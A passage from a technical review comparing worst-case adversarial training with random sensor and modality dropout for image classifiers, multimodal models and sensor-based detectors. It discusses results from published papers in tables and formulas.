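Neither test switched a sensor off completely, though the camera test may have come close. Six kinds of strong blur all left CRN with an mAP between 0.353 and 0.358, which suggests that the front camera was contributing almost nothing and the remaining score came from the radar and the car's other cameras. The radar test removed a specified number of points but did not search for the most harmful ones to remove, so it is weaker evidence about a worst-case attacker. It also left 30% of the points in place, whereas a jammer that disabled the radar would remove them all.

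Other recent work does remove whole sensors. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) blanks out modalities at random during training, and its tests include complete lidar blackouts and missing camera views. *MambaFusion* (2026) also uses random blanking, with a probability of 0.15, to train a detector that combines cameras and lidar. The detector kept 85.2% of its normal mAP without the cameras and 67.3% without the lidar. If an attacker can disable only one of the two modalities, these two tests cover every case, so 67.3% is the worst case for an attacker who must disable the same modality throughout. Both percentages compare the trained detector with itself, so they don't measure how much random blanking helped or how much it reduced accuracy on clean data.

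## Image classifiers attacked with blanked-out patches

A camera has a small sensor for each pixel, so a black square on the image removes the readings of a group of neighbouring sensors. Labelled photographs are plentiful, so researchers can vary the amount of training data and see how much the defence needs. In *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) found that with few training images, adversarial training can lower accuracy under the attack it is meant to defend against. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered images, so in those cases it isn't worth using, however often attacks occur.

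### Directed attacks

Most research on adversarial training assumes slight changes to the image, which can fool a classifier without making the object harder for a person to recognise. A sticker on a stop sign, by contrast, hides some of the evidence that the sign is a stop sign. Clarysse and colleagues call an attack "directed" if it efficiently removes information about the class. More formally, this means that the most harmful attack on any classifier that makes few errors on normal inputs closely resembles the most harmful attack on a perfect classifier. They also require the correct label to stay the same, so the sticker may not cover the whole sign.

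Jamming a sensor is a directed attack in this sense if every good classifier needs that sensor, but not if the sensor matters only because of a quirk in one classifier's training.

### Splitting robust error

Robust error is the share of inputs that a classifier gets wrong when the attacker makes the most harmful permitted change, or 100% minus worst-case accuracy. Clarysse and colleagues split it into ordinary error on clean inputs and susceptibility, the share of inputs on which an attack can change the prediction:

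$$\text{robust error}\;\le\;\text{clean error}+\text{susceptibility}$$

Adversarial training reduces susceptibility, but low susceptibility alone doesn't make a classifier good, since one that gives every input the same label has none. Clean error plus susceptibility is an upper limit on robust error because it double-counts inputs that the classifier already gets wrong and whose label an attacker can also change. The exact robust error is the clean error plus the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but an attacker can make it get wrong.

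The main experiment with blanked pixels used CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 photographs in ten classes. The attacker blacks out one 2 × 2 square, or 4 of the 1,024 pixels. The test tried every position of the square on every image to find the worst case. Training approximated the worst case with the most harmful of four promising positions, chosen using the gradient of the loss. The table gives results in percent for four networks trained on only 500 images. The "spoiled" column is robust error minus clean error.

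| Network | Training | Clean error | Spoiled by attack | Robust error | Susceptibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet34 | Standard | 44 | 20 | 64 | 50 |
| ResNet34 | Adversarial | 52 | 14 | 66 | 40 |
| ResNet50 | Standard | 45 | 17 | 62 | 47 |
| ResNet50 | Adversarial | 53 | 15 | 68 | 45 |
| VGG11 | Standard | 40 | 15 | 55 | 43 |
| VGG11 | Adversarial | 48 | 15 | 63 | 34 |
| VGG16 | Standard | 41 | 19 | 60 | 48 |
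| VGG16 | Adversarial | 50 | 15 | 65 | 42 |

Susceptibility fell in all four networks, but clean error rose by 8 or 9 percentage points and robust error by 2 to 8. On VGG11, the attacker could still make just as many correct answers wrong as before, so the whole drop in susceptibility came from images that the network misclassified even without an attack.

When Clarysse and colleagues searched more candidate positions per image for harmful squares during training, susceptibility fell further, but clean error rose by even more, making the overall result worse. This conflicts with the usual advice to train against the strongest attack available.

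With enough training images, the ranking reverses and adversarial training does better. Clarysse and colleagues plot this crossover for CIFAR-10 but don't state the sample size at which it occurs, which must be above 500 images.

The training settings leave some doubt about the size of the gaps in the table. Standard training penalized large weights 100 to 300 times as strongly as adversarial training did. Clarysse and colleagues tuned both methods for low robust error, but they used the same adversarial training settings on all four networks, so a finer search over settings might have narrowed the gaps.

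### Why the training can backfire

Clarysse and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in a simple linear model. One feature equals a when the label is +1 and −a when it is −1. The other features, which outnumber the training examples, are noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The attacker can shift the informative feature towards zero by less than a, so it always keeps the right sign. A classifier that used only this feature would therefore never be wrong, with or without an attack.

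Training looks for the weights that separate the two classes by the widest margin, which is where gradient descent on the logistic loss ends up. If training assumes shifts of up to ε_train and the real attacker uses ε_test, both smaller than a, then

$$\text{robust error}=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{(a-\varepsilon_{\text{train}})(a-\varepsilon_{\text{test}})}{\sigma\gamma}\right)$$

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and γ is the margin by which the noise features alone separate the training examples. With so few examples, some weighting of the noise always separates them by chance, and the margin widens as the number of examples falls. Robust error rises with every increase in ε_train, whatever the strength of the real attack.

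Suppose there are two training examples, (3, 2, 0, 1) with label +1 and (−3, 0, 2, 1) with label −1. Only the first feature is informative, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2. Standard training gives weights proportional to (3, 1, −1, 0). The second and third features receive some weight only because they happen to differ between the two examples.

Adversarial training against shifts of up to 2 replaces the first readings with 1 and −1. The weights become (1, 1, −1, 0), so the classifier now gives the real signal no more weight than the accidental correlations.

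| Training | Error on clean inputs | Error under a shift of 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 0.07% | 14.4% |
| Adversarial | 14.4% | 36.2% |

In this model, training against an attack does as much damage to clean accuracy as the attack itself does to the standard classifier.

The theorem covers a sensor that is weakened rather than fully disabled, because without its only informative feature the classifier would have nothing to work with. It also assumes there is no second informative sensor to which training could shift weight. In a handwritten digit, by contrast, many pixels help identify the class, and the test deleted pixels at random. This may be why FDROP could beat an ordinary SVM with only 100 training images.

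### Birds and hand gestures

For a task with higher accuracy, Clarysse and colleagues pasted photographs of water birds and land birds onto random backgrounds. The attacks changed the bird's brightness or added motion blur, which degrades pixels without blanking them. Against the brightness attack, adversarial training did worse than standard training with fewer than about 200 images and better with more. Against blur, it did slightly worse with 20 images but better with 50.

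Stopping training early, a common remedy for overfitting, did not remove the problem. With 20 images and the brightness attack, robust error was 33.5% after adversarial training and 29.1% after standard training.

In the published version, Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2023) also report that, against small changes spread over the whole image, adversarial training lowered robust error even with 20 images, although it still raised clean error. Scarce data alone therefore does not explain the failure against blanked-out patches.

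The hand-gesture experiment did use black squares, with a linear classifier and 300 training images from ten people. Robust error rose with the size of the square used in training, and the learned weights relied more on the background. (The formula printed for the attack chooses a square from the classifier's weights without using the brightness of the covered pixels, so it may miss the worst position.)

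### Blanked squares with full training sets

*Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* tests worst-case training on full datasets, starting from networks pretrained on other images. The training is meant to improve PatchCleanser, a defence that blanks out parts of an image to cover a malicious patch. PatchCleanser guarantees the right answer for an image if the classifier labels it correctly whichever two squares from a fixed grid are blanked out.

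The share of images with this guarantee is therefore the worst-case accuracy against an attacker who can blank any two of those squares. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, each square in the finer grid covers about 9.5% of the image.

The table compares training on randomly placed squares with training on the most harmful squares that a greedy search finds. Each cell gives clean and worst-case accuracy in percent. Clean accuracy is measured on the whole PatchCleanser procedure. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and ViT is a vision transformer.

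| Data and network | Random squares | Harmful squares | Break-even attack rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 81.1 / 50.9 | 80.8 / 56.6 | 5% |
| ImageNet, ViT | 83.1 / 58.1 | 82.0 / 62.3 | 21% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 97.5 / 77.8 | 97.5 / 84.3 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | 98.6 / 87.9 | 98.8 / 92.0 | 0% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 87.6 / 52.6 | 86.7 / 61.0 | 10% |
| CIFAR-100, ViT | 92.4 / 69.1 | 92.1 / 74.5 | 5% |
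| SVHN, ResNet | 95.2 / 55.5 | 95.3 / 67.5 | 0% |
| SVHN, ViT | 97.2 / 67.5 | 97.1 / 76.8 | 1% |

Worst-case accuracy rose by 4 to 12 points, and clean accuracy never fell by more than 1.1 points. These squares hide far more of the image than the 2 × 2 masks did, so the amount of the image hidden cannot explain why adversarial training failed on 500 images. But the baseline is a network already trained on random blanks, so the table does not show how much clean accuracy drops relative to ordinary training.

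A thorough search also helped this time. With ResNet on CIFAR-10, training with an exhaustive search gave a worst-case accuracy of 85.1%, compared with 84.3% for a greedy search and 79.6% for blanking the region that a heat map marked as most important.

### Attackers who choose the pixel values

In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) model a printed sticker as a rectangle whose position and content the attacker chooses, so the attacker can do more than blank pixels. They first tested networks trained against small changes to every pixel. On a face-recognition task with ten people, an attacker wearing patterned glasses that covered 6.5% of the image cut the best such network's accuracy to below 40%. That network's accuracy on normal images was below 70%, about 20 points lower than the original network's.

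Training on the rectangles gave much better protection against glasses and stickers. *Open-set Adversarial Defense with Clean-Adversarial Mutual Learning* (2022) reports that adversarially trained networks were 87.5% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 60.3% accurate on TinyImageNet under rectangle attacks, counting only classes known from training. *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (2020) reports that training against patches, unlike training against invisible changes, did not significantly reduce clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 or on German traffic signs.

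Other attackers change a few scattered pixels to any values. The leading defences, sAT and sTRADES, are forms of adversarial training that use the gradient-based attack from *Sparse-PGD* (2024). sTRADES uses a loss that balances clean accuracy against robustness. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares several attacks that may change 20 of a CIFAR-10 image's 1,024 pixels. The table gives the percentage of images that each network still classifies correctly.

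| Attack | sAT | sTRADES |
| --- | --- | --- |
| σ-zero, an attack that seeks the fewest changes | 78.4 | 85.8 |
| Sparse-PGD, better of two versions | 75.0 | 80.5 |
| Random search | 35.2 | 61.4 |
| Random search guided by gradients | 34.8 | 58.0 |
| Sparse-PGD and both random searches combined | 31.9 | 56.3 |

Testing sAT only with the attack used to train it would have given a robust accuracy of 75%, more than twice the true figure. Gradients are misleading on these two networks, but random search doesn't depend on gradients because it simply keeps any change that raises the loss.

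The defences still improve accuracy under attack considerably. A standard network of the same design gets 0.1% of images right when an attacker changes 10 pixels. Networks trained against small changes to every pixel get 3% to 12% right when an attacker changes 20 pixels.

The table also shows how much clean accuracy sTRADES can have lost at most. Its highest accuracy under any of these attacks was 85.8%, so its clean accuracy is at least that high, and it has lost at most 14.2 points even compared with a perfect network. It gained about 56 points under attack, so the break-even attack rate is no more than about 20%, unless someone finds a stronger attack.

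Much of that robustness depends on computationally intensive training. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) reports that using fewer attack steps during training cut robust accuracy from 36.2% to zero for sAT and from 61.7% to 31.0% for sTRADES. Some of this training is unnecessary for a defender concerned only with dead pixels. The attacker can set pixels to any value, including black, so these networks train against every blanking attack of the same size and many other attacks that a disabled sensor could never produce.

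## Text and image classifiers that lose a whole modality

A classifier that reads both text and images loses one of its two modalities entirely if someone blocks the text. This can remove much more of the input than blanking out a patch of a photograph, which leaves most of the image in place.

Ma, Ren and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of this in *Are Multimodal Transformers Robust to Missing Modality?* They used ViLT, a transformer (a neural network that uses attention to let every part of the input draw on every other part), to predict a film's genres from its poster and a plot description. The films came from MM-IMDb, a set of about 26,000. The score is macro F1, which combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of true cases found for each of 23 genres, then averages the results.

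| Training | Test | Macro F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Posters and text | Everything present | 55.3 |
| Posters and text | 30% of the text available | 31.2 |
| Posters and text | 10% of the text available | 23.1 |
| Posters only | Posters only | 35.0 |
| Ma and colleagues' method | 10% of the text available | 37.3 |

The model in the third row did much worse than the poster-only model, even though it had all the same posters plus a tenth of the text.

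Their method trains one network on three tasks at once, with weights λ that balance them:

$$L=\lambda_1L_{\text{image}}+\lambda_2L_{\text{text}}+\lambda_3L_{\text{both}}$$

Each task has its own classification token, an extra input element that the network uses to make its prediction. Attention masks stop the image token from drawing on the text, and the text token from drawing on the image. Without these masks, the score fell from 37.3 to 23.0. The method also searches for the layer at which text and image should start to interact, alternating between adjusting the network on training data and adjusting the choice of layer on validation data.

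With 10% of the text, Ma and colleagues' method beat ordinary training only when it combined the three tasks with the layer search. Ordinary training scored 23.1, the three tasks alone 22.6, and the layer search alone 17.3. Ma and colleagues nevertheless write that both components improve robustness.

The effect on complete inputs is unclear. The paper lists the same scores for the method and plain ViLT on MM-IMDb (55.3) and on Food-101, a set of food photographs with text (92.0% accuracy). It reports a separate comparison only for Hateful Memes, where the task is to spot hate speech in captioned pictures. The method did 2.3% better than plain ViLT on that task with both text and image present.

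It is also hard to explain why the jointly trained model scored 35.0 on MM-IMDb with no text at all, the same as the poster-only model and well above its own 23.1 with a tenth of the text. If that figure is right, the model's difficulty on this dataset comes from mixing complete and incomplete inputs.

### Dependence created by joint training

In *Do More Modalities Always Help?*, Sui, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested complete removal much more broadly, in 27 combinations of model and dataset. They compared models trained and tested on text and images, trained and tested on text alone, and trained on both but tested on text alone. The datasets were Hateful Memes, IU-XRay (chest X-rays with radiology reports) and SNLI-VE, which asks whether a sentence fits a picture. The table gives four of the 27 results, as F1 scores. Cross-attention fusion lets each modality's features draw on the other's,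 concatenation simply joins them, and BLIP-2 is a pretrained vision-language model.

| Model and data | Trained and tested on both | Trained and tested on text | Trained on both, tested on text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-attention, SNLI-VE | 86.64 | 81.85 | 66.35 |
| Cross-attention, Hateful Memes | 68.82 | 68.41 | 57.63 |
| Concatenation, IU-XRay | 86.41 | 81.94 | 80.70 |
| BLIP-2, SNLI-VE | 81.72 | 77.51 | 70.64 |

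On SNLI-VE, removing the image lowers the cross-attention model's score by 20.29 points. A model trained only on text scores 4.79 points below the cross-attention model with both inputs, so that much of the drop comes from losing information the text cannot supply. The other 15.50 points come from the cross-attention model's dependence on the missing image.

Across all 27 settings, the average loss was 4.74 points, of which 1.43 came from missing information and 3.31 from dependence. A few bad cases raised the average a lot; in half the settings, dependence accounted for less than 1.4 points. But the joint model did worse than the text-only model in every setting.

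Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Plug, Play, and Fortify*, found much the same with three kinds of image. On CASIA-SURF, a set of colour, depth and infrared pictures of faces, a classifier trained jointly on all three but given only the colour picture was right 80.10% of the time, compared with 91.06% for one trained on colour alone. The joint model was less accurate in five of the six incomplete combinations, and 0.33 points more accurate in the sixth, depth and infrared together.

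The rule with perfect clean accuracy in the three-sensor example was an extreme case of this dependence.

Sui and colleagues looked for signs of the dependence in the networks' parameters. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix, and the matrix's singular value decomposition ranks directions in the input by how strongly the layer responds to them. The researchers measured the angles between the leading directions in the joint model and those in the text-only model. An angle of zero would mean that both layers respond most to the same features. In the cross-attention model on SNLI-VE, the average angle was about 16° in a layer where text and image interact and only 2° in the final classifier.

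Across the 27 settings, models with larger rotation angles in these interaction layers also lost more performance when the image was missing. The correlation was 0.91 after adjusting for differences between model families. This doesn't establish that the rotation causes the loss, because a task that depends heavily on images could easily produce both larger angles and larger losses.

### Repairing a trained model

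Their remedy, Geodesic Unlearning, tests the idea more directly by undoing part of the rotation. It splits the matrix of one layer into a main part, built from the leading input directions V, and a remainder R. It then turns those directions towards the text-only model's and puts the layer back together:

$$W'=R+U\Sigma V(\eta)^{\top}$$

U holds the layer's output directions and Σ their strengths, and neither changes. At η = 0 the layer is unchanged, and at η = 1 its leading directions match the text-only model's. The experiments use eight directions and η = 0.75, so an angle of 16° between the two models' directions shrinks to 4°. The program selects a layer that combines a large angle with features that point towards the wrong class on inputs the model misclassifies.

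The table compares this edit with joint supervision, a simpler method that trains the network from scratch on each example both with and without its image. All figures are for the cross-attention model on SNLI-VE. The break-even attack rates are approximate because they are calculated as if F1 were accuracy.

| Method | Image missing | Both present | Break-even attack rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
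| Ordinary training | 66.35 | 86.64 | |
| One-layer edit | 74.41 | 86.53 | 1% |
| Joint supervision | 79.92 | 85.70 | 6% |
| Joint supervision, then the edit | 80.09 | 86.51 | 1% |

The edit recovered about half of the 15.50 points lost to dependence, which is good evidence that this layer caused much of the problem. The evidence is weaker elsewhere, such as on BLIP-2, where the edit changed the score by 0.01. Joint supervision raised the BLIP-2 score by 4.41 points when the image was missing and lowered it by 0.53 when the image was present. Sui and colleagues suggest that the dependence in such models is spread over many layers.

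The edit can also lower accuracy on normal inputs more than it raises accuracy under attack. On A-OKVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures, it raised accuracy without the picture from 38.94% to 41.07% but lowered accuracy with the picture from 50.79% to 47.40%. At those rates, the edit improves overall accuracy only if attacks remove the picture from more than about 61% of inputs.

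Switching to a text-only classifier whenever the image is missing would do better in both of these tests. It would score 81.85 on SNLI-VE and 47.17% on A-OKVQA, and the joint model could still handle complete inputs with no loss in accuracy. Geodesic Unlearning requires a trained text-only model as its reference, so a developer who has applied it already has this second classifier. *Robust Multimodal Learning with Missing Modalities via Parameter-Efficient Adaptation* (2023) rejects using a separate model for every combination of modalities, on the grounds that storing and choosing between so many is infeasible. But two modalities require only three models, compared with 1,023 for ten. A system that switches between models, like any mask-aware classifier, needs a reliable way to detect that the image is missing.

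### When the attacker chooses the modality

The edit and the joint supervision both prepare the model for losing only the image, but an attacker may be able to remove the text instead. Sui and colleagues also measured the effect of removing the text from the cross-attention model's input. The figures in brackets are the scores of models trained only on the remaining modality.

| Data | Both present | Image missing | Text missing |
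| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hateful Memes | 68.82 | 57.63 (68.41) | 63.32 (66.58) |
| IU-XRay | 84.57 | 80.00 (80.97) | 73.58 (75.32) |
| SNLI-VE | 86.64 | 66.35 (81.85) | 64.48 (68.74) |

On SNLI-VE, removing the text does more harm than removing the image, because it leaves a picture with no sentence to compare it with. Even a model trained for missing text scores only about four points more than the jointly supervised model. Joint supervision's gain of 13.57 points with the image missing therefore helps a great deal when a camera breaks, but almost not at all against an attacker who can reach either input, since that attacker can remove the text instead.

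Sui and colleagues also edited models towards an image-only reference, which raised the SNLI-VE score with text missing from 64.48 to 66.61. They report this as a separate experiment, and don't give scores for a single model tested both with text missing and with images missing. That test could be useful because, in the camera and lidar experiments, training against attacks on one sensor often made the detector more vulnerable to attacks on the other.

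### ModalImmune

*ModalImmune* (Fu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trains classifiers that identify sentiment or emotion from text, audio and video. In about one training batch in five, the training program selects one modality and withholds it from the part of the network that combines them. It also adds a penalty that pushes that modality's internal features towards random noise, so that the network has to work without them. In the other batches, the network trains normally and a generator learns to fill in randomly masked modalities.

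A bandit algorithm makes the choice. Such an algorithm picks repeatedly from a few options and gradually favours those that have paid off. Here the reward for picking modality m is the squared change in the loss when m disappears, averaged over the examples in the batch B:

$$\ell_m=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\big(L_i(\text{all})-L_i(\text{all except }m)\big)^2$$

The bandit's reward squares the change in loss, so it favours influential modalities. This is a step towards worst-case training, but the two can disagree because squaring discards the sign. Suppose that removing the audio raises the loss by 1 on one example and lowers it by 1 on another, while removing the video raises it by 0.5 on both. An attacker who must remove the same modality from both examples would choose the video, since removing the audio leaves the average loss unchanged. The bandit would favour the audio, because its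 reward is 1 for the audio and 0.25 for the video.

The bandit also makes one random choice for the whole batch, with probabilities based on earlier batches, instead of searching for the most harmful removal. Fu and colleagues distinguish their method, ModalImmune, from adversarial training. It is better described as random modality removal that favors influential modalities.

Even that preference may be slight. The paper gives the bandit's learning rate as ln K/(KT), for K modalities and T rounds. At that rate, if one of three modalities always earned the maximum reward of 1 and the others earned nothing, the bandit would choose it only a little over 40% of the time by the end of training, compared with 33% under uniform random choice. The usual formula has a square root, which would make the bandit favor the highest-reward modality much more strongly, so the paper's version may be a misprint.

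Accuracy on CMU-MOSI, a sentiment dataset, was as follows when the task was to tell positive from negative.

| Modalities available | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Text, audio and video | 92.1% |
| Text and audio | 92.7% |
| Text and video | 92.2% |
| Text only | 91.2% |
| Audio and video | 71.7% |
| Audio only | 70.2% |
| Video only | 69.7% |

The paper reports an average accuracy of 81.5% across the six incomplete cases. An attacker would remove the text, which lowers accuracy to 71.7%. Removing the audio as well would lower it by only two more points. The 71.7% is still 5.6 points higher than the best of the seven rival methods in the same comparison. Accuracy without the audio or the video is slightly higher than with all three inputs present, presumably by chance.

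On complete inputs, ModalImmune scores 92.1% on CMU-MOSI and 91.7% on the larger CMU-MOSEI, against 87.4% and 87.7% for the best rivals. But those rivals are different systems from the ones in the missing-modality comparison, and they differ from ModalImmune in much more than the destruction of modalities. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about how the destruction affects accuracy on complete inputs.

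Fu and colleagues ran ablations, removing one component of the method at a time. Average accuracy with modalities missing fell from 81.5% to 77.7% without the vectors that describe each modality's general character, to 78.9% without the reconstruction module, and to 80.3% without the fusion module. They removed other components too, but no ablation switches off the destructive batches or replaces the bandit with uniform random choice, so the ablations don't show how much either contributes. Raising the share of destructive batches from 10% to 30% changed accuracy by only 0.1 points, which could mean that the method is insensitive to its settings, as the paper concludes, or that the destructive batches contribute little.

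### Weighting the modalities during training

Lu and colleagues try to prevent the dependence from forming. They argue that a network soon comes to rely on whichever modality is easiest to learn, and then stops improving on the others. Networks tend to learn broad, smooth patterns before fine detail, so for each modality the program computes the ratio of smooth to fine structure in the images. With T standing for a modality's ratio divided by the average over all modalities, its weight in training is

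$$K=1.5-\frac{1}{1+e^{-6(T-0.7)}}$$

On CASIA-SURF, the depth images have by far the highest ratio. The ratios the paper reports give depth a weight of 0.5 and colour and infrared almost 1.5 each, so training gives each of the two weaker modalities about three times as much weight as depth. The weights depend only on the images, and the program never checks which missing modality does the most harm.

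Lu and colleagues added this weighting to two classifiers already designed for missing modalities and tested them with every combination of modalities missing. Their results therefore include the exact worst case for an attacker who removes the same modalities from every input.

| Classifier | Complete inputs | Worst case, one removed | Worst case, two removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SF-MD | 97.39% | 93.26% | 83.92% |
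| SF-MD with weighting | 98.93% | 96.62% | 92.13% |
| MMANet | 99.13% | 96.99% | 89.96% |
| MMANet with weighting | 98.74% | 96.60% | 93.49% |

The weighting improved every result for SF-MD, including accuracy on complete inputs. For MMANet, the stronger classifier, the effect depended on how many modalities the attacker could remove. When the attacker could remove two, the weighting raised accuracy under attack by 3.53 points and lowered accuracy on complete inputs by 0.39, so it improves average accuracy only if more than about 10% of inputs are attacked. When the attacker could remove only one, the weighting lowered accuracy both with and without an attack.

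### Training on the worst combination

Distributionally robust optimisation comes closer to worst-case training. It divides the training data into groups and lets an imagined opponent decide how much each group counts. With L_g for the average loss on group g and q_g for its weight, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{q}\;\sum_g q_g\,L_g(\theta)\qquad\text{with } q_g\ge0,\;\;\sum_g q_g=1$$

The opponent does best by putting all the weight on the group with the highest loss. If there is one group for each mask, and every group contains every training example, the resulting objective is the one for an attacker who must use the same mask on every example.

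*REMIND* (2026) applies the idea to medical data, grouping patients by which combination of modalities they have. A few combinations are common and most are rare, so ordinary training neglects the rare ones. The method gives more weight to the groups on which the model does worst. But the groups contain different patients, and those who have had only one test may be healthier, or harder to diagnose, than those who have had five. The model's loss on a group therefore reflects which patients are in it as well as which data are missing. An attacker can remove a modality from any patient, so to protect against attacks, each group would have to include every patient.

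The objective also has a weakness in tasks like SNLI-VE, where losing one modality does severe damage that training can barely repair. Training would concentrate on inputs without text, where the model can gain about four points, and neglect inputs without images, where it can gain 15. This focus is correct if the attacker can remove the text, but wasteful if only the camera is exposed.

Most methods sample the combinations at random instead. *Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence* (2026) uses complete inputs 25% of the time, each of the three combinations that lack one modality 15% of the time, and each of the three that lack two 10% of the time. *Gradient-Guided Modality Decoupling for Missing-Modality Robustness* (2024) draws a few combinations, such as five, at each training step, because the number of possible combinations doubles with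 every added modality. It reports similar results to training on all of them. *ShapKO* (2026) blanks out more modalities in medical records that are already incomplete.

When an attacker can remove either the image or the text, the two losses to consider are A, the average loss with the image missing, and B, the average loss with the text missing. Balanced random training minimises (A + B)/2, and worst-case training against a fixed mask minimises the larger of A and B. If the classifier with the lowest (A + B)/2 has A equal to B, it also minimises the larger loss, because any other classifier has an equal or higher (A + B)/2, and its larger loss is at least that value.

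The two methods also agree if the network can detect which input is missing and has enough capacity to learn a rule for each case, because it can then minimise A and B separately. The separate tokens in Ma and colleagues' network make this easier. The methods disagree most when the losses are unequal and the network must increase one to reduce the other, as in Kim and Ghosh's linear model.

If balanced training perfectly minimizes the average of the two losses, its worst-case loss is at most twice the best achievable, because the larger of two losses is at most twice their average. With 20 sensors and one removed, the same argument shows only that the bound is 20 times the best achievable.

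None of this holds for an attacker who picks a modality for each input separately. Suppose one meme is hateful only because of its caption and another only because of its picture, and the classifier's loss is 1 when the decisive part is missing and 0 otherwise. Removing both captions gives an average loss of 0.5, and so does removing both pictures, so the losses are balanced. But an attacker who removes the caption from the first meme and the picture from the second raises the average loss to 1.

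## Training on random sensor loss instead

Random sensor dropout takes less computation than worst-case training because it chooses masks at random instead of repeatedly searching for the most harmful one. Most recent methods for missing modalities use it. Its supporters also argue that accidents disable far more sensors than attackers do, so models should be trained for average sensor loss rather than the worst case.

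### The average loss over every deletion

Marginalized corrupted features (MCF), a method from van der Maaten and colleagues, is a form of random dropout that calculates the average loss over all possible combinations of missing features, as if the training set contained infinitely many damaged copies of every example. Ordinary dropout blanks out some features in each training example and relies on covering enough combinations that way.

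The calculation is short for a linear model with squared loss. Suppose each feature is independently set to zero with probability q, and otherwise divided by 1 − q. The division keeps the average reading at x_j. The average squared reading is x_j²/(1 − q), so the variance is x_j² q/(1 − q). An expected squared error is the square of the average error plus the variance, and the variances of independent deletions add up:

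$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w\cdot\tilde{x}-y)^2\big]=(w\cdot x-y)^2+\frac{q}{1-q}\sum_j w_j^2x_j^2$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the undamaged example. The second penalizes large weights, more heavily for features with large values. (The paper's formula for the best weights has q(1 − q) in place of q/(1 − q), which doesn't match its own table of variances.) For the input (1, 1, 1) with label +1 and q = 0.5, weights of (1, 0, 0) and weights of one third each both fit the undamaged input perfectly, but because of the penalty, the expected loss is 1 for the former and 1/3 for the latter.

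Applied to the three-sensor example from the start, with unlimited training data, the formula gives these rules:

| Deletion probability q | Weights | Clean | Worst case, one sensor off | One random sensor off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (1, −1, 0) | 100% | 50.0% | 78.0% |
| 0.2 | (1, −0.80, 0.47) | 99.8% | 69.3% | 86.7% |
| 0.5 | (1, −0.50, 0.83) | 97.0% | 80.4% | 90.1% |
| 0.9 | (1, −0.10, 0.99) | 93.2% | 84.0% | 87.6% |

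Random deletion protects against an attacker here, even though training doesn't involve searching for the worst mask. Deleting each sensor 20% of the time raises worst-case accuracy by 19 points and lowers clean accuracy by 0.2 points, so it improves overall accuracy once more than about 1% of inputs are under attack. As the deletion probability q approaches 1, the weights approach (1, 0, 1), the fixed rule with the best worst-case accuracy.

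Of these four settings, q = 0.5 does best when one random sensor fails, and q = 0.9 does best against an attacker. A developer who trains on random losses can still choose q based on the worst mask, which in this example means testing three masks.

### The case against preparing for the worst

Van der Maaten and colleagues criticize worst-case training as complicated and slow, hard to adapt to different models and kinds of damage, and designed for a scenario "very unlikely to be encountered in practice". MCF's training time grows only in proportion to the number of examples. MCF also lets a developer set a separate deletion probability for each sensor, based on how often that sensor fails. To defend against attackers, the developer could set a higher probability for a sensor that anyone in the street can reach.

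The objection about likelihood is valid for accidental sensor loss. Whether it is valid for attacks depends on the break-even rate, which in turn depends on how much the defence lowers accuracy on normal inputs.

MCF often improved accuracy on normal inputs. It made fewer errors than standard training in five of six tests on sorting web pages, news articles and product reviews, with no words deleted from the test documents. On the reviews it cut errors by up to 22%, with deletion probabilities of 0.8 or 0.9. On CIFAR-10 photographs, a logistic classifier's error fell from 32.5% to 29.4%, even with all 50,000 training images. But these classifiers had thousands of features, and the words in a review are more interchangeable than eight sensors on a machine. A review that lacks a few words still reads like a review, and the writer might well have chosen other words anyway.

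An experiment on MNIST digits with randomly deleted pixels compared MCF with FDROP, which trains a linear classifier against the most harmful deletions. When half the pixels were missing, MCF improved on ordinary training by 40% with squared loss, 47% with exponential loss and 60% with logistic loss. The logistic version beat FDROP at every level of deletion, while the other two beat it only when many pixels were missing. Part of the difference could come from the loss function, since FDROP uses the hinge loss. However, the later test of dropout for support vector machines also favoured random deletion.

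Van der Maaten and colleagues conclude that training for the average case is better. This is unsurprising for random deletion, since MCF trained on the kind of damage used in the test and FDROP trained on a different kind. Like Globerson and Roweis's own tests of FDROP, the comparison provides little evidence about performance against an attacker.

### Earthquakes, boreholes and machines

In *Two kinds of robustness are not the same*, Kurosawa (2026) reports a much larger effect in neural networks that detect events in sensor recordings. He combined earthquake recordings from Japan's Hi-net network, vibrations of industrial machines, and signals from a borehole in Utah, where an optical fibre acts as a long string of sensors. He reduced every recording to eight channels of 256 samples and trained the networks to tell whether an event was present.

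During training, each channel was blank with probability 0.2, independently, but at least one was always left on. The metric is AUC, the area under the ROC curve, which equals the probability that the detector scores a random recording with an event higher than a random recording without one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. CEPHALON is Kurosawa's own design, with several redundant internal pathways.

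| Detector | Sensor dropout in training | All channels | Four lost | Seven lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CEPHALON | No | 1.000 | 0.741 | 0.543 |
| CEPHALON | Yes | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.586 |
| Convolutional network | Yes | 0.999 | 0.986 | 0.744 |
| Temporal convolutional network | Yes | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.750 |
| Small transformer | Yes | 0.991 | 0.899 | 0.698 |

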